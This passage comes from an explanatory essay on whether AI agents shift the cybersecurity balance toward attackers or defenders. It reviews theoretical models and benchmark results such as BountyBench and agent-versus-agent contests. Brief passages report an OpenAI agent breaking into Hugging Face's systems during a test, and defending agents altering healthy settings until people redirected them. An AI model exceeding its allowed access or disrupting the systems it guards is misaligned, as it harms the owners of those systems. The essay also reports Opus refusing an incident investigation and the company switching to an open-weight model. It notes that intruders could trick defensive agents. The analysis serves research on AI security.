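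Chismon himself says that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, and that organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way" while researchers work on it. His NCSC colleague Chichester is more hopeful, and in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* he urges defenders to use the new models to their advantage, since "attackers aren't omnipotent".

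### One flaw is enough

The best-known argument that the skill helps attackers more is that a defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Lohn imagines a weak attacking agent that finds 1,000 flaws and a much stronger defensive agent that finds and fixes a million. If the defensive agent misses even one of the attacker's 1,000 flaws, the attacker has a way in.

The attacker's chance of having a flaw that works depends on how much its flaws overlap with those the defender has fixed. Suppose the defender has fixed 99% of all flaws, and each of the attacker's 1,000 flaws is a random draw from all flaws, fixed or not. The chance that all 1,000 have been fixed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the attacker almost certainly has at least one that works. Even if the defender has fixed 99.9% of all flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of having one that works.

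But the stronger agent might find everything that the weaker one finds, and more. In that case the attacker has no flaws left to exploit, and needs an agent at least as good as the defender's. Lohn presents both possibilities without choosing between them. Each is probably partly right, because some flaws are easy enough for any competent agent to find, while others turn up only when someone happens to look in the right place. The "one flaw" argument is strongest for the second kind.

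### What repeated attempts add up to

People who make this argument usually add that attackers lose little when an attempt fails. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300.

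An agent that lets an attacker make more attempts with the same resources helps the attacker even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If the number of attempts rises from 100 to 300, the defender would have to cut the chance of success per attempt from 1% to about a third of 1% to keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once at 63%.

Failures are not always free, however. Lohn points out that a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's methods, or the servers from which the attack came, and the defender can then block them. Suppose each failure has some fixed chance of ending the whole campaign. The attacker now has to succeed before getting caught, and the 95% falls quickly:

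| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance of success within 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

If one failure in ten ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success is about 9% whether they make 300 attempts or 3,000. An agent that reads every security alert could therefore help a defender more than an agent that multiplies attempts helps an attacker.

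The table assumes that a caught attacker cannot start again. Lohn suggests that replacing blocked servers and false accounts could become the bottleneck for attackers if AI speeds up everything else. But a criminal who only wants money can move on to a company that watches less carefully. Detecting an attack at one company then protects others only if defenders share what they have learned, which they often do automatically, for instance through antivirus updates.

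The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they are not. Suppose an attacker uses the same exploit against the same company 300 times, and 1% of companies have the flaw. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the attempts either all succeed or all fail, so the overall chance also stays at 1%. In a less extreme case, one company in five has a weakness that gives each attempt a 5% chance, and the other four are immune. The average is again 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts against a randomly chosen company succeeds is about 20%.

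Shared causes therefore protect the individual target, although they don't reduce the average number of successful attempts. A more capable agent could weaken this protection, an effect that a simple count of attempts doesn't capture. A basic automated attack repeats one method, while a good agent can study each failure and try something different. That makes the attempts less alike and moves the result back towards 95%.

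### An attack takes several steps

The defenders' counterpart to "one flaw is enough" is the argument that an attacker has to get past every defence, so only one needs to work. Lohn describes an intruder who must contact a machine without setting off the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and copy data out without triggering a system that looks for unusual behaviour.

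If there are five such barriers and the intruder has an even chance of passing each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. This doesn't contradict the argument about repetition, which is about many campaigns rather than the steps within one. At 3% per campaign, an attacker who runs 22 independent campaigns has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

As with other long tasks, an improvement at each step has a larger effect on the whole. If the chance of passing each barrier rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of passing all five rises from about 3% to 33%. The defender would then need about 15 barriers with that 80% pass rate to bring the overall chance back to roughly 3%. Lohn expects AI to let organisations run more defences at once, which would help. Sometimes, though, attackers face only one barrier. The Heartbleed flaw let them take other people's private information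 directly from websites, because the sites kept it on the same servers that they opened to every user.

Models can already chain many steps together. Happe and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. Lohn had written only a year and a half earlier that AI was often too unreliable to work without supervision.

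Speed also matters, because layers of defence exist partly to give people time to notice an intruder. The NCSC warns in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* that attackers moving at machine speed leave fewer chances to detect and respond to them. This is one reason the agency is building its own agents, despite Chismon's doubts.

Defenders can also slow an attack down by locking an account after several wrong passwords, or by requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes important files or copies a large amount of data. A more intelligent attacker has to wait as long as anyone else, unless it finds a way around the rule. These rules also delay honest employees.

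### Defenders know more and may get better tools

Defenders choose how to arrange their networks and can inspect almost anything on them, so they should know more than an intruder does. However, they often fail to use this advantage. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the offensive cyber team at the US National Security Agency, who said his people put in the time to know a network better than those who designed it.

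AI agents could tell both attackers and defenders things they don't know. An agent could read the logs that a defender has no time to read, which may contain signs of an intrusion. It could also explain a power station's control systems to an attacker who has broken in but may not understand them. Lohn thinks attackers gain more than defenders from that kind of explanation, because the station's own engineers already understand the equipment.

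The makers of closed software have a similar advantage because they can have an agent search all of its source code, the human-readable form of a program, for flaws, while outsiders usually have only the finished program. With open-source software, attackers can search the same code on their own computers without alerting anyone. Even for closed software the advantage is shrinking, since Happe and colleagues note that language models can now convert finished programs back into source code.

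Once an attacker is inside a network, the defender has another advantage. The defender can run a large model on powerful machines and give it as much data as it needs. The intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computers or send data to a model elsewhere, and either could attract attention. But the intruder may also be able to turn the defensive agent against the network by tricking it into shutting down healthy machines.

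Developers can favour defenders by giving them new models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Lohn distinguishes three situations: a few organisations control the best models, a few organisations have the best models but can't control how customers use them, or capable models spread to everyone. Early access helps defenders most in the first situation. It gives them time to find and fix flaws, but this only helps if they install the fixes before attackers obtain a comparable model.

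Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's model Opus to investigate. Happe and colleagues report that Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can use such models too, and can remove any built-in safeguards.

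### Which improvements help which side?

Lohn considered several aspects of AI progress separately, including speed, scale, expertise and reliability. Most of them helped both attackers and defenders in some way.

| Improvement in AI | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert skill becomes widely available | Criminals and terrorists could acquire abilities that only leading states had | Small organisations could protect themselves almost as well as large ones |
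| Agents work reliably without supervision | An agent could operate inside an isolated network without instructions from outside | An agent could investigate alerts day and night |
| Slow tasks become faster | Attackers could prepare a campaign in days or weeks instead of months | Defenders could test and install updates sooner, if approvals keep up |
| Programming becomes cheaper | There is more software to attack | Agents could rewrite insecure code that nobody wanted to work on |

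Each improvement helps most where it removes the main obstacle, so expert skill helps a small water company with no security expert more than it helps a software giant or an intelligence agency that already employs hundreds. Lohn sees more room for defenders to gain from speed because attackers already act quickly, but defenders will get faster only if a shortage of staff was slowing them down, not the approval process.

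In his summary for CSET, the Georgetown research centre where he works, he concludes that defenders could use their power to impose delays and gain more from AI than attackers do, if AI can reliably do the tasks that currently overwhelm them and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. He thinks this is far from guaranteed. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, because attacking costs so much less than defending. They cite research on attackers hiding new flaws inside apparently helpful patches, where the attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence.

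These judgements are compatible, since one is about what defenders could achieve and the other about what is likely to happen first.

### When does publishing knowledge help defenders?

People who discover a software flaw usually tell the software's maker, wait for a patch and then publish the details. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether AI researchers should follow the same practice. Some researchers had defended releasing models that could write fake news by arguing, as security researchers do, that attackers would get the technology anyway and that openness helps people prepare.

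Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

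The same two considerations apply to defenders. Publication also helps them more when it prompts many people to look for a solution, when an effective solution exists, and when that solution is easy to spread.

Software flaws meet these standards well. Attackers may well find a flaw without help, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. The case for publication is weaker for industrial machinery because its owners install patches slowly, but publication at least leads to a patch they can install.

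In other fields, the same knowledge can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which are useful, and replace locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. If India and Pakistan had learned how to enrich uranium from papers published in the 1960s, each would have been better able to destroy the other's cities, but the centrifuge designs would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

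Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles these cases more than it does a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector, which is a reason not to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth.

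Agents change who gains from the publication of a technical paper. Someone who could not have understood the paper can now ask an agent to apply it, so publication now helps people with less skill. But an agent that can discover the knowledge by itself makes publication less important, because its user no longer needs the paper.

Releasing a hacking agent also differs from publishing a flaw. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students how to break into systems. A researcher who finds a flaw can warn the company responsible and wait for a patch, but the developer of an agent that can attack almost anything has no single company to warn, and no patch will make the agent safe to release. Defenders can fix the flaws it finds one at a time, but only where a fix exists.

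## Does the balance shift as both sides grow more capable?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that equal improvements in attack and defense don't generally cancel out. If attackers and defenders both get agents that are twice as good at finding flaws, people may end up safer or less safe than before.

Scholars often describe the balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defence. They ask how the ratio changes when both sides invest more. Investment can mean capability as well as money, since an agent that searches twice as fast has much the same effect as twice as many people searching.

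### A system with ten flaws

Their model of software security starts with a system that contains N hidden vulnerabilities. The attacker puts effort A into finding them and the defender puts in effort D. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A), the smaller of N and A, and the defender finds min(N, D).

A vulnerability is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The defender misses a share (N − min(N, D)) / N of all vulnerabilities. If the two sides search independently, the defender will on average have missed that same share of what the attacker finds. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with, E[S], is the number found multiplied by the share missed:

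E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The two sides are equally matched in every row, but the attacker's position improves until each side finds half the flaws, then worsens until nothing is left to exploit. Growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

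An attacker who always puts in twice the defender's effort does better, but the number of zero-days they can expect also rises and then falls. They can expect 3.2 when the defender's effort is 2, 5 when it is 5, 2 when it is 8, and still none when it is 10.

In the model, an attacker needs 1.25 units of effort to expect one zero-day against a defender whose effort is 2. That rises to 2 units against a defender whose effort is 5, and to 5 units against one whose effort is 8. A defender who goes from 2 to 5 works 2.5 times as hard, while the attacker has to work only 1.6 times as hard to still expect one zero-day. When the defender goes from 5 to 8, which is 1.6 times the effort, the attacker has to work 2.5 times as hard.

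### Why the advantage changes sides

When both sides have searched only a little, they have mostly found different flaws, and the attacker benefits from every flaw the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. As both sides search more, the attacker at first finds more of these flaws. But the number of flaws is finite, so the defender eventually reaches defensive saturation, having covered nearly all of them. After that, it hardly matters how well the attacker searches.

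Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. In their example, a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets. If each side has two units, the defender puts 0.2 at each point because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With four units on each side, only 0.8 get through, and with five, none do.

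France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications on its eastern border, did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War exploited that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

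- Local defence superiority: where the defender has covered a point of attack as fully as possible, attacks there almost always fail.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to succeed somewhere, because the attacker's coverage of that point is much better than the defender's.
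- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

The pattern can arise without all four. But if one fails, there is no guarantee that defenders eventually benefit from growth on both sides.

### What if agents also create flaws?

The ten-flaw model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but programmers constantly write new code, and agents help them write more. If effort on each side rises from 5 to 10 while the number of flaws stays at ten, expected zero-days fall from 2.5 to 0. If the number of flaws also doubles, to 20, the defender still finds only half of them, and expected zero-days double to 5. As long as the number of flaws grows as fast as the ability to find them, defenders never reach saturation.

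Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this. They expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appear. One way to do this is to search code for flaws before releasing it, so that most never reach users. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, describes an optimistic future in which agents continuously scan software written by other AI systems and repair the flaws they find. He notes that this would require different software licences, because vendors currently decide when to issue patches.

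### What if patches take time?

The model also assumes a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Two models from 2026 drop that assumption and represent flaws as a queue waiting for someone to patch them.

In the model of Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In one example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5, while attackers exploit more flaws the longer the queue gets. The researchers then made everything four times as fast, including the arrival of flaws. The average backlog stayed the same, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. (The published rates don't quite add up, since more flaws arrive than leave, but a fourfold rise is what one would expect from speeding up every process equally.)

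This result depends heavily on flaws arriving faster. If the rate stayed at five flaws per unit of time, defenders working four times as fast could patch ten in that time, and the same assumptions would give fewer than 0.1 exploits. The same fourfold improvement on both sides therefore makes things much worse or much better, depending on whether AI also increases the supply of flaws.

Equal progress can hurt defenders even if the supply of flaws stays constant. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who draw others to the flaw they are working on, so their number can grow faster and faster until someone patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they work through the queue of patches.

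In the researchers' example, each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so attackers multiply at a net rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. They can patch at a rate of 1, but new flaws use up 0.80 of that, leaving 0.20. Both defensive rates are higher than the attackers' net rate, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times.

If both sides become twice as capable, the patching rate rises to 2, or 1.20 after accounting for new flaws, so patching is no longer a problem. Discovery doubles to 0.50. But attackers attract others at a rate of 0.80 and still leave at 0.25, so they multiply at 0.55, faster than defenders discover flaws. Most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but a few stay hidden for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

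Putting intermediate values into the same formula shows what happens on the way:

| Capability of both sides, relative to today | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 34 |
| 2 | No upper limit |

This is the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. A little progress on both sides helps defenders by clearing the queue of patches, but further progress helps attackers. The infinite average isn't literal, since the number of attackers in the world is limited. If attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, as in a second version of the model, the average always stays finite. Still, the example shows that defenders can improve at every task and lose ground because of their slowest one. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed budget does best by making discovery exactly as fast as patching, after allowing for new flaws.

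Real patching is less orderly than in either example. Yun and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that very long delays were much more common than a standard queueing model predicts. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, reports that AI had made it faster to find flaws but not to repair them.

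Some systems can therefore reach saturation long before others. According to Schneier on Security, defenders will probably win eventually where software is easy to patch and check, as with phones, web browsers and major internet services. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems will take longer, and there may be a few years of constant hacks first.

### What if there is no end to the flaws?

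Any fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, but there may be so many that the limit makes no practical difference. Suppose a country's software contains a million flaws and each side can find 1,000 of them at random. The attacker can expect to find 999 that the defender has missed (zero-days). If both sides become ten times as capable, the attacker can expect 9,900, almost ten times as many. Equal progress would start to favor the defender only after each side could find 500,000.

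Flaws can also lie in how parts of a system work together. Ten programs form 45 possible pairs, and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of programs more than quadruples the number of pairs to check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that attackers have a limited search to do, while the defender's task grows with the number of combinations.

Against this, *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that AI can move software from sparse to dense searching. Until recently, nobody had looked for flaws in most code, because skilled people were scarce. The post's guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If so, that code is past the halfway point where the advantage changes sides, although this does not apply to machines running unpatched copies.

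### Attacks that no one can block

Local defence superiority fails when the defender can know all about an attack and still be unable to stop it. The economist Tom Cunningham compares plugging holes in a wall with watching them. Better hole-finding on both sides helps a defender who can plug the holes, since they eventually run out, but it helps the attacker if the defender can only watch them, because nobody can watch an unlimited number.

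Cunningham makes a similar distinction about forgery. A buyer who wants good wool can test the wool itself, and a perfect test makes cheating impossible. Someone who wants to know whether a letter is from 1850 is asking about its history, which may have left no mark on the paper. A forger with an equally good test can keep correcting the letter until it passes, so the forger wins as the technology approaches perfection on both sides. Cunningham describes his models as very loose, but this one explains why more investment in detectors may never lead to saturation.

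A defender with a better model may still be vulnerable to some attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that attackers with a somewhat weaker model might design a toxic agent for which a stronger model can't easily find a cure. The paper adds that the balance between attack and defense matters most when a technology nears its performance ceiling, because defenders can then no longer rely on having the better model.

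The condition of aggregative success is easier to accept for software, but it assumes that every way into a system has been listed. A company that has patched every flaw can still lose its data to a dishonest employee. The condition can also overstate attackers' strength, because a single successful break-in may achieve very little against a company that has good backups and keeps its systems separate.

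### When both sides find the same flaws

In the basic model, the two sides search independently. If each finds five of the ten flaws, the defender misses, on average, 2.5 of the attacker's five. But if both sides use the same agent in the same way, they may find the same five, which leaves the attacker with none to exploit. At the other extreme, an attacker who avoids every flaw the defender has found can exploit all five that it finds.

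Overlap therefore helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that AI may increase it, since automated tools may resemble one another more than human experts do. That could offset some or all of attackers' early advantage, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Overlap seems to be low among human searchers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to find the flaws that defenders had found. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study up to 2019 supported his view, though not conclusively.

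Attackers have a reason to keep overlap low. The LessWrong post gives the example of fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Two people who fuzz the same code in the same way find much the same flaws, so attackers concentrate on code they know nobody has fuzzed. The author expects that two people who review the same code with the same AI model would also find similar flaws. Attackers could respond by using a different model or looking at neglected code. Overlap also helps the defender only if the defender patches the flaw before the attacker uses it, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's single-round model leaves out this timing.

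### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows their pattern. They use an existing model in which a ship faces A missiles and fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

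Suppose a ship's interceptors work half the time and every missile that gets through hits. One missile against one interceptor produces 0.5 hits on average, and ten against ten produce 5. Half the missiles get through on average however much both sides grow, as long as they grow equally. But if a single hit sinks the ship, going from one on each side to ten cuts its chance of survival from one in two to about one in a thousand.

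Defenders would reach saturation only if they could surround the ship with interceptors that blocked every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this unlikely even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a larger missile defence effort, the American Cold War programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy spending.

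Drones might be different because a defensive drone can hover in one place, coordinate with others and attack several targets one after another. Enough of them might be able to fill the air around a ship, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would eventually benefit if both sides used larger swarms.

### Has the balance changed in the past?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that history gives little reason to expect AI to change the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The share of the world's population that dies in war varies enormously from year to year, but it shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs.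 Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favours attack may change the balance of power very little.

A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which usually describes how easily one state can take territory from another. A shift towards defenders can raise the death rate, because wars can last longer and kill more people when defence is strong, as in the First World War. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have controlled in the distant past, so the balance does not appear to have been stable.

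The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can do lasting harm, since a society that a stronger neighbour has destroyed gains nothing if the neighbour later loses its advantage. And while the average death rate has no trend, the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. One commenter explains this increase differently, saying that wars used to be local, while the world wars involved many countries at once. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it hardly affects a worldwide average.

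The reply correctly describes what the figures measure. But deaths matter as well as the balance to anyone asking whether harm grows with capability, and Tabarrok's evidence shows that better weapons have not led to a steady rise in the average death rate. People adapt by making peace or avoiding danger as well as by building defences. The evidence can't show how long adaptation takes, or whether it would work against an attacker that did not need to defend itself.

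Technology has sometimes shifted the balance. Machine guns and barbed wire made conquest much harder in the First World War, which Europe's leaders failed to foresee. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can do this. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did, change how an existing form works, as machine guns did, or increase how much each side brings to the same contest. Their model of scaling describes only the third, but AI agents could do all three at once.

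### Is there a single balance at all?

Some scholars think the question itself rests on a confused idea. The political scientist Jack Levy made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). He found that writers had used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean how easy it is to conquer territory, the features of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. A claim that makes sense under one definition can be implausible or empty under another. For example, the claim that an offensive advantage leads states to strike first is informative if the advantage means that conquest is easy, but true by definition if it means an incentive to strike first. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague and too broad to be useful in theoretical analysis.

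Cybersecurity has the same problem. Lohn lists several things the balance could mean, including money spent, damage done, influence over other countries, and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Even one of these is hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. He doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, and prefers to ask which way AI will shift the current situation.

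Later scholars have put more weight on how people use a technology. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that how armies use their forces in battle affects who wins about as much as the size of those forces or the quality of their technology. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* examines Stuxnet, an attack on an Iranian nuclear facility that used four zero-days. She concludes that any measure of the balance has to include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs, and that the skills of the organisations involved significantly affect the balance. She also finds that attackers have less of an advantage against physical equipment than against information networks. ISSF's *Roundtable 10 6* summarises her view as being that some kinds of offence have an advantage against some kinds of defence, and that technology alone does not determine the outcome.

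Institutions matter for AI in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools. This makes it hard for defenders to adopt them where reliability is essential, while attackers don't have this constraint.

These criticisms apply most strongly to claims about a whole technology. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for instance, recommends spreading dual-use technology that favours defence and restricting technology that favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. This advice can work for a narrow tool, but a general-purpose agent may favour defenders when the target is a web browser and attackers when it is a power station. Garfinkel and Dafoe largely avoid the problem because they define each balance for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of actors. Their approach also means that a result about zero-days in one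 system can't show whether AI favours attackers in general.

### When a moderate advantage is the worst

A large advantage for attackers is not always worse than a moderate one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021) modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. In their model, the states' welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest when attackers have a moderate advantage, and somewhat higher than that when attackers have a large one.

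When defence is much easier than attack, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When attack is much easier, war is likely, but it tends to be small and quick. In between, states have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are longer and more destructive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when defence is much easier, arms cost 2 and there is a 1% chance of a war costing 100, for an expected total of 3. In the intermediate case, arms cost 15 and there is a 20% chance of a war costing 100, for a total of 35. When attack is much easier, arms might cost 5, with a 60% chance of a war costing only 20, for a total of 17.

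Bressler and colleagues' examples include the Warring States periods in China and Japan and the two world wars. If they are right, a technology that reduces a very large offensive advantage to a moderate one could leave both states worse off, even though each finds it easier to defend itself. But the model is about states that can threaten each other, and much of cybersecurity is different. A hospital doesn't deter criminals by threatening to hack them, so it benefits from any improvement in its defences that criminals can't match.

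## What has happened in cybersecurity as AI has improved?

Theory does not settle whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. The evidence comes from experiments in which agents attack and defend the same software, and from records of the flaws that real attackers have used. Two experiments from 2025 tested models that are now well out of date, but their results still show how much the answer depends on how success is defined.

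### The same flaws, attacked and patched

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. The payment for reporting each flaw, called a bounty, ranged from $10 to $30,485. The benchmark had three tasks. In Detect, an agent had to find a flaw with no hint of where to look and prove it with a working exploit. In Exploit, it received a description of the flaw and had to write the exploit. In Patch, it received the description and had to repair the code.

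An exploit counted only if it worked on the flawed software and failed on a repaired copy. A patch counted only if the researchers' own exploit failed after it was applied and the software still passed its tests. For example, one flaw let a customer delete another customer's project, and a successful patch had to prevent this without breaking logins or ordinary project management.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three were commercial coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with two different models. The other five used a simpler program the researchers had written, in which a model typed commands directly.

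| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple program with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Simple program with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Simple program with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Simple program with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
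| Simple program with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The commercial agents were much better at patching than at exploiting. In the simple program, the two scores were closer, and which was higher depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched more flaws than it exploited in Claude Code, but exploited more than it patched in the simple program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. If so, developers can favour defence through the tools they give a model, without changing the model.

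Refusals may explain some of the gap. Codex CLI refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, while the other agents almost never did.

None of the agents was good at finding flaws, the step that attack and defence share. The best completed only five of the 40 Detect tasks. When the researchers told agents which general category of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so an agent with enough computing power could try them all.

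Bounties put a price on finding and repairing a flaw, but not on the damage an exploit could do, so the experiment can't show whether a 90% patch rate outweighs a 47.5% exploit rate. It also assumes that a patch takes effect immediately, without anyone having to install it.

### Contests in which defenders had to keep services running

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform for practising computer security. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its team's machine, while the attacker had only the address of the opposing one.

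With two teams in each match, there were 46 results for each role. Attackers broke in 13 times (28%), and defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times (54%), a statistically significant difference. But defenders' success rate fell to 24% when success also required keeping all their services running, and to 15% when it also required that nobody broke in. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28%.

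Balassone and colleagues call this near-parity and present it as a challenge to the claim that AI favours attackers. But with only 46 results, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. On the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-percentage-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers.

The researchers also made the standard stricter only for defenders. An attacker who had merely got in still counted as successful, although the platform awarded points for going further. Applying stricter standards to both sides gives a different picture:

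| Standard | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Broke in: 28% | Patched at least one flaw: 54% |
| Stricter | Captured an ordinary user's secret file: 13% | Also kept every service running: 24% |
| Strictest | Captured the administrator's secret file: 2% | Also had no intruders: 15% |

Defenders are ahead in every row, and fall behind only when their stricter standards are compared with the attackers' loosest. The right comparison depends on how much damage an intruder can do at each stage, which the data don't measure. The 15-minute limit also held attackers back, because a full attack takes several steps.

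Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other 11, both teams had the same attack score, and the team whose services had stayed up more won. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, and people had to redirect the agents. This fits Chismon's argument that defenders can break what they are protecting.

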